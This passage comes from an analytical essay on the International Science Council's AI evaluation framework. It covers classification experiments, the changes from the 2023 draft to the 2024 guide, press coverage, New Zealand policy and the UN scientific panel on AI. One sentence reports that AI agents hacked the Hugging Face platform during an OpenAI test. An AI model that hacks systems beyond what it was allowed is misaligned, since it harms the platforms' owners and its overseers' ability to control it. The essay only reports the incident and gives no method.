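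Participants did fairly well on where a system was used and whom it affected, but badly on technical matters. For three of the seven systems, their answers on how the data were structured were no better than random. With the OECD version, they agreed on the level of autonomy for only one system, a tool that predicts harmful interactions between drugs. For that tool, 76% chose "medium", while the experts had chosen "low". Performance improved when Aiken gave participants a summary of the categories. They also seemed to judge autonomy better when the levels had descriptive names, such as "action" and "decision", instead of "high" and "medium". Their most common complaint about the task was unclear definitions, followed by too few examples.

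If people disagreed about autonomy when they had definitions, officials who have only the ISC's open question will probably disagree more.

But the experiment can't give an error rate for the ISC table. The participants were members of the public who spent about 11 minutes on the whole survey, whereas an official could spend weeks and question the supplier. Eleven US government employees who tried the shorter frameworks matched the experts on 58% of answers, compared with 52% for the public, but the group was too small to prove much. The experts also disagreed on some systems, which makes accuracy an unreliable measure. And the experiment did not cover most of the ISC's social questions or any of its geopolitical ones. It tested whether people choose the same label, while the ISC mainly wants them to notice issues they would otherwise miss. A better test would give two groups of officials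 the same product, give only one group the checklist, and compare the problems they found.

In June 2021, the OECD held a public consultation that asked people to classify real systems with a fuller version of its framework. It received more than 850 surveys on seven example systems, but only 151 were complete. Respondents were more consistent about specific applications, such as credit scoring, than about general ones, such as voice assistants. They also left many technical questions blank or marked them as uncertain. The ISC's table has about twice as many criteria as the OECD's, so voluntary users may well leave it unfinished too.

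In the consultation, an average of 80% of the answers agreed on whether a model was generative or discriminative, although 31% of respondents were unsure or gave no answer. That question now separates few agents. Only 56% agreed on the system's level of autonomy, which is one of the most important questions when assessing an agent.

After the consultation, the OECD reworded several questions and put curly brackets around criteria that are hard to answer. A short note in its two-page overview could wrongly suggest that objective information is available for the bracketed criteria, but the full report makes the meaning clear. The brackets are an imperfect guide, since the OECD put them around the generative question but not around autonomy. Still, an official can use them to see which answers may need more than public documents. The ISC table has no such marks, so a question about a system's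 industrial sector looks as hard to answer as one about the quality of its training data.

### Objectivity, later review and the missing case studies

When the draft came out, Sridhar made a stronger claim for the framework, telling Koi Tū that it gives "a layer of objectiveness" to a subject people have usually treated subjectively. She said users could record their views, then return in a year or two to see whether the risks had appeared and whether their measures still suited the technology.

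The CSET and OECD results count against the claim of objectivity, because they suggest that two officials answering the same questions would often give different answers on technical matters. The checklist can still make their judgements visible. If one official calls the benefit agent's autonomy low and another calls it high, a colleague can see the disagreement and ask for their reasons.

Her point about later review is more persuasive, because even a subjective answer is useful if someone writes it down with a date. But many of the questions are only about whether something "could" happen, and no later event can show that a "yes" was wrong. The welfare ministry would learn more by predicting that the agent will close fewer than 200 claims a month by mistake and then counting those mistakes. Users can easily add columns to the spreadsheet for the evidence, the person responsible and the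 date of the next review, although the ISC doesn't tell them to. A supplier can also replace the model behind an agent during a wait of a year or two, so the ministry would do better to repeat the review after every major change.

People who commented on the draft suggested including case studies to test the framework and show how it works in practice. The International Science Council decided against this, saying that case studies would take a lot of work and might narrow different groups' views of how the framework could be used. It said that policy-makers working with experts in a particular place or field were better suited to writing them.

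This argument has some merit. An example about European welfare offices could mislead a ministry in a country where most people claim benefits through a village official. Specialists can also adapt a general framework to their own field, as British health bodies did when they adapted the OECD's scheme to assess medical technology. The OECD's slides on that work list topics such as clinical liability and patient consent, which a general checklist is unlikely to cover in enough detail.

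But the OECD had published four worked examples with its framework, covering credit scoring, a Go-playing program, factory management and GPT-3, and the health bodies still adapted it. One of the main complaints in CSET's experiment was also that there were too few examples. A better reason for leaving out case studies is that a careful one would need access to a real system and its developer. Two or three short invented cases from different countries would have taken much less work and shown users how detailed an answer should be and what to do when answers conflict.

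## How the framework was received and revised

The International Science Council published a draft of the framework on 23 October 2023, with a comment form on its website. In a notice on the International Political Science Association's site, the Council also invited AI researchers and practitioners to respond by 31 December. It made public only two specific comments on the draft, one of which was a request for case studies.

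### Comments and press coverage

In the guide, the International Science Council (ISC) reported "significant support from many experts and policy-makers". It said many of them had endorsed an adaptable framework that covers everything from individuals to whole systems. The other specific comment it reported was that some effects, such as disinformation, belong under several headings. The ISC didn't give the number of replies or report any objections, and web searches turn up no published responses to the draft.

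Outsiders can't check how strong support for the framework was. The support may well have been genuine, but the framework is a voluntary checklist, so companies and governments had little reason to argue with it, and people who thought it useless could ignore it.

Most of the press coverage repeated Koi Tū's releases. RNZ's *'Good and bad purposes' of new tech examined in new report* (April 2024) consisted mainly of Gluckman's remarks and credited the guide to his think tank. Wright (2024), in *Kiwi researchers launch global emerging tech framework*, also drew on his speech and the guide but quoted no outside experts. HRM Asia's *New Zealand leads the authorship of AI international framework* called the guide the first of its kind for global policy-makers, although half its criteria came from an OECD publication released two years earlier.

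HRD's *New Zealand researchers lead framework for AI use* added a survey finding that only 12% of New Zealand organisations had an AI policy. But it attributed to Gluckman the view that AI will either "create a nirvana" or "destroy the world", which he had called too simplistic. It also repeated the drafters' overly broad account of the EU AI Act.

Newshub's *New Zealanders warned they need 'transition plan'* (2023) contained more original reporting. Newshub interviewed Sridhar, who warned of more convincing scams and job losses on an unprecedented scale, but also expected large productivity gains. It also quoted Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington. He criticised the government's record, saying New Zealand was "floundering" in its regulation of AI. Nobody in the coverage examined or criticised the checklist's questions.

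Sridhar softened one of her claims. The "layer of objectiveness" she described to Koi Tū in 2023 became "a layer of structure" in Koi Tū's April 2024 release, a claim that is much easier to defend.

### What changed in the checklist

Between the two versions, the checklist grew from 66 criteria to 74. The ISC added ten and dropped two.

| Dimension | 2023 draft | 2024 guide | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
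| Individual / self | 14 | 16 | Self-expression; human-machine interaction | – |
| Society / social life | 7 | 6 | – | Equity |
| Economic context (trade) | 7 | 9 | Interoperability; digital divide | – |
| Civic life | 4 | 7 | Social licence; Indigenous knowledge; scientific system | – |
| Geostrategic / geopolitical | 6 | 7 | Dual-use applications; fragmentation of global order | Trade and trade agreements |
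| Environmental | 1 | 2 | Energy source | – |
| Data and input | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| Model | 12 | 12 | – | – |
| Task and output | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| Total | 66 | 74 | 10 | 2 |

All the additions concern effects on people, economies, states or the environment. The dual-use line is probably the most important, because the draft's table referred to military use only by including "defence" in a list of industries. The self-expression line is only partly new, because its question about false claims of expertise had previously appeared under manipulation.

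The drafters explained the additions only briefly, writing that the revision reflected growing concern since October 2023 about AI's effects on critical systems and on scientific and Indigenous knowledge. They added a line for each of the two kinds of knowledge but none for the financial and legal systems, which they named in the same passage.

Under "Equity", evaluators had asked whether a technology was likely to reduce or increase economic, social, educational or geographical inequalities. Parts of this survive elsewhere. "Digital divide" covers digital inequalities, but only whether they get worse. "Public education" covers inequity among students, and the human rights line mentions fairness. But there is no longer an obvious place to record that a system will raise profits while lowering wages, or that it will bring specialist medical advice to remote villages.

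The revised framework also keeps part of the question about trade agreements. "Interoperability" covers barriers to free trade, and "Fragmentation of global order" covers incompatible blocs of regulation. Neither prompts an official to check whether a planned rule would break a treaty, such as one that limits a country's power to make companies store data locally. The omission is strange because the ISC still lists trade negotiators among the intended users.

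### Changes in wording

Several rewordings moved the checklist further from the balance between benefits and harms that Gluckman claimed for it. In the draft, the International Science Council had evaluators ask whether a system could affect human rights and personal wellbeing "and in what direction". The 2024 versions omit those words. The rights question is now whether the system affects human rights "fundamentally", which could lead an evaluator to pass over smaller effects. The question on news media was whether public debate would become "more or less polarized", and is now only whether it will become polarised.

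Another cut weakened the question on evaluation. In 2023, it covered methods to evaluate a system's output "or deal with unforeseen emergent properties", meaning abilities or behaviour that nobody planned. The 2024 question covers only output. Two other lines cover whether a model changes in use and whether anyone can predict jumps in its abilities, but neither requires a plan for dealing with unforeseen properties. An agency with a good accuracy test could now answer the question satisfactorily without having decided who would shut the system down if it began doing something new. The cut is hard to justify because the drafters themselves warned about properties that emerge only after release.

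The change to "Optionality" is smaller but could matter to someone refused a loan. Under the draft, evaluators would ask whether users could opt out and whether they should be able to challenge or correct the output. Under the guide, they ask whether users can opt out "or" challenge the output, so a system that offers only one could pass.

The ISC also tied one of its broadest questions to AI. The "human evolution" question used to be whether "the technology" could change human evolution, which is reasonable to ask about gene editing. It is now about large language models and artificial general intelligence, which weakens the ISC's claim that the framework transfers immediately to synthetic biology.

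Some edits were improvements. The disinformation question is now whether the system under review would help states and others spread falsehoods, which an evaluator can investigate. It had been a general question about whether spreading them is easier. The health care line now includes self-diagnosis, which is sensible because people describe their symptoms to chatbots.

In the surrounding text, the ISC added horizon scanning, government use of AI and public discussion to its list of uses. It also made its wording slightly more cautious. Where the draft stated that better decisions "are more likely" if users consider every domain, the guide has "seem more likely".

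### From a maintained framework to a spreadsheet

In 2023, the International Science Council said its most useful contribution would be to "produce and maintain" a framework. It said that, depending on the response, it would form an expert working group from different disciplines, regions and backgrounds to develop the framework further. In the 2024 guide, it wrote only of producing a framework and didn't mention a working group. It didn't explain the change, although it described the response as strong.

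A working group could have brought in people from outside the drafters' circle and kept the technical questions up to date. Gluckman was inconsistent about whether the text was finished. In a single speech he called the guide "a definitive but short document", said it was not meant to be definitive, and described its checklist as provisional.

The ISC gave users an editable Excel version and offered an open-source format on request. A ministry can add questions about AI agents without waiting for the ISC to revise the framework. But edited copies will differ more and more, which works against one of the guide's stated purposes, a common set of categories. Nobody is responsible for collecting good additions and sharing them with other users.

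The ISC was still promoting the 2024 guide at a UN science forum in 2025. Its slides for the forum, *Science and AI for the SDGs* (the UN's Sustainable Development Goals), called the guide a "comprehensive, science-based framework" and directed decision-makers to the spreadsheet. That September, the ISC published newer papers on AI, but they covered the use of AI in science and the environmental impact of that use.

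No later edition of the guide is known, and the ISC's page for the draft still directs readers to the 2024 version as the new one. This is weak evidence, since a later edition could exist elsewhere. The framework's influence on scholars has not been measured, and measuring it would require a citation count.

### The search for users in New Zealand

New Zealand was a likely early adopter, because both drafters had advised its government and its science and technology minister, Judith Collins, was a guest at the launch. Two months later, she asked a cabinet committee to agree on an approach to AI in *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper released by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. The paper recommends promoting the OECD's AI principles and doesn't mention the ISC guide. Collins argued that New Zealand's trusted partners shared these principles, an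 advantage that a scientific council's guide could not offer.

She also warned that regulating on the basis of "speculated harms" might be too broad and damage productivity. Many of the ISC's questions are about what a system could do, so she may have thought they encouraged speculation. But the guide can also help a government decide against regulation, as Gluckman said at the launch. The minister's plans included risk guidance for companies and a new way of checking AI in public services, the kinds of practical steps between principles and law that the ISC had in mind.

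The New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI Framework*, which is voluntary for agencies, is also based on the OECD's principles. It acknowledges other guiding frameworks, but it is unconfirmed whether the ISC's is one of them. The New Zealand framework's five principles include accountability and transparency, while the ISC guide was meant to supply the next step, a list of things to check.

Sridhar worked on a project where the checklist might have been useful, advising New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs with colleagues from two universities on how to check the public sector's use of AI. *Scoping an AI assurance regime*, by Jackson, Dobbie and colleagues, reviewed the approaches of Britain, Canada, Estonia, Finland, New South Wales and the United States, and found that all of them used some kind of tick-box assessment. The team's main report, which is undated, doesn't mention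 the ISC's checklist, perhaps because the two had different purposes. The team wanted tests of whether a particular use was safe, lawful and worth the cost, and said the proposed system should not address AI's wider social effects, which take up much of the ISC's table.

In September 2026, Gluckman co-wrote a commentary, *Moving in parallel*, that raises a more serious problem for the checklist (Lala, Erwin and Gluckman, 2026). It lists the charters, toolkits and frameworks that already guide New Zealand's use of data and AI, and the ISC guide is not among them. Lala, Erwin and Gluckman object that agencies are largely left to interpret and check their own commitments. They argue that "self-design, self-assessment and self-auditing" is not defensible if a government wants to keep public acceptance. They propose an independent body with legal powers to review high-impact systems, publish its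 findings and recommend that harmful uses stop.

This is consistent with the 2024 guide, which the ISC offered as a basis for formal assessments as well as for voluntary use. A national body with legal powers is also much more manageable than a worldwide assessor run by a scientific council. But by the standard of the 2026 commentary, it is not enough for an agency to fill in the ISC table about its own system; someone independent would have to check the answers and be able to act on them.

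### The UN's scientific panel

Governments began assessing AI soon after the ISC decided not to. According to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on advanced AI, with the backing of the countries at the Bletchley summit. The announcement came on 2 November 2023, ten days after the ISC published its draft.

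The UN General Assembly then established a permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, following a commitment member states made the year before. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. The IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* gives their term as February 2026 to February 2029. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

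The panel's main task is to assess AI as a whole by reviewing existing research each year and describing AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It can also issue short briefs between annual reports. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reported that the panel published a brief on AI agents in September 2026, after agents hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started. Because one company's test prompted it, this brief is closer than the annual review to what the scientists had originally asked of the ISC.

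The preliminary report covers similar ground to the ISC's table. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in society, such as health and education
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
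- management, governance and reliability

Child safety is more prominent here than in the ISC's framework, where children appear only as one example of the people a system may affect. The overlap in subjects does not prove influence, because any broad survey of AI would include most of them.

Searches found no sign that the ISC was involved in the UN's scientific panel. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. However, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, is one of the ISC's advisers. It is unconfirmed whether the panel used the ISC framework in its report. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the panel's definition of AI to earlier wording from the OECD and the EU AI Act, and objects that the revised version obscures the people who build the systems.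 The OECD's work therefore appears to have shaped the panel's report, as it did the ISC's checklist and New Zealand's policy.

### Independence from government and industry

The 2024 guide made a larger claim about independence than the 2023 draft. The draft's ideal was independence from government and industry "claims", but in the guide the International Science Council said it had developed its framework independently of their "interests". Showing that no government or company interest influenced a document is much harder than ignoring a company's sales pitch.

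One reason for doubt is where the questions came from. About half of the criteria come from the OECD, whose members are governments, and most of the other older ones come from a report that Gluckman co-wrote at the OECD's request. The launch also associated the ISC with one state. At the New Zealand ambassador's reception, Gluckman thanked the country's government for supporting an ISC committee on freedom and responsibility in science for a decade, and praised New Zealand as a valuable partner. He also mentioned that the French government hosts the ISC in Paris.

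There is still a good case for the claim. Hosting a party for the finished document does not mean the embassy wrote it, and if New Zealand's government had wanted the guide for its own purposes, its minister would probably have used it two months later. Most of the OECD's questions are factual, such as how large a dataset is, and leave a government little room to favour itself. The ISC also added questions that governments and companies may find uncomfortable, about military uses, state disinformation and technology firms with the powers of states.

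The UN panel had a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and choosing its experts, while richer countries opposed giving them any. Almost everyone agreed that technology companies should be kept at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The ISC's record looks better on this point because it named no company employees among its advisers.

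But the panel publishes its full membership, whereas the ISC thanked "many others" for comments without naming them. The guide doesn't state who paid for the work or whether the drafters had other interests. The ISC could have made its claim much easier to test by publishing the comments it received, with the names and employers of commenters willing to be identified.
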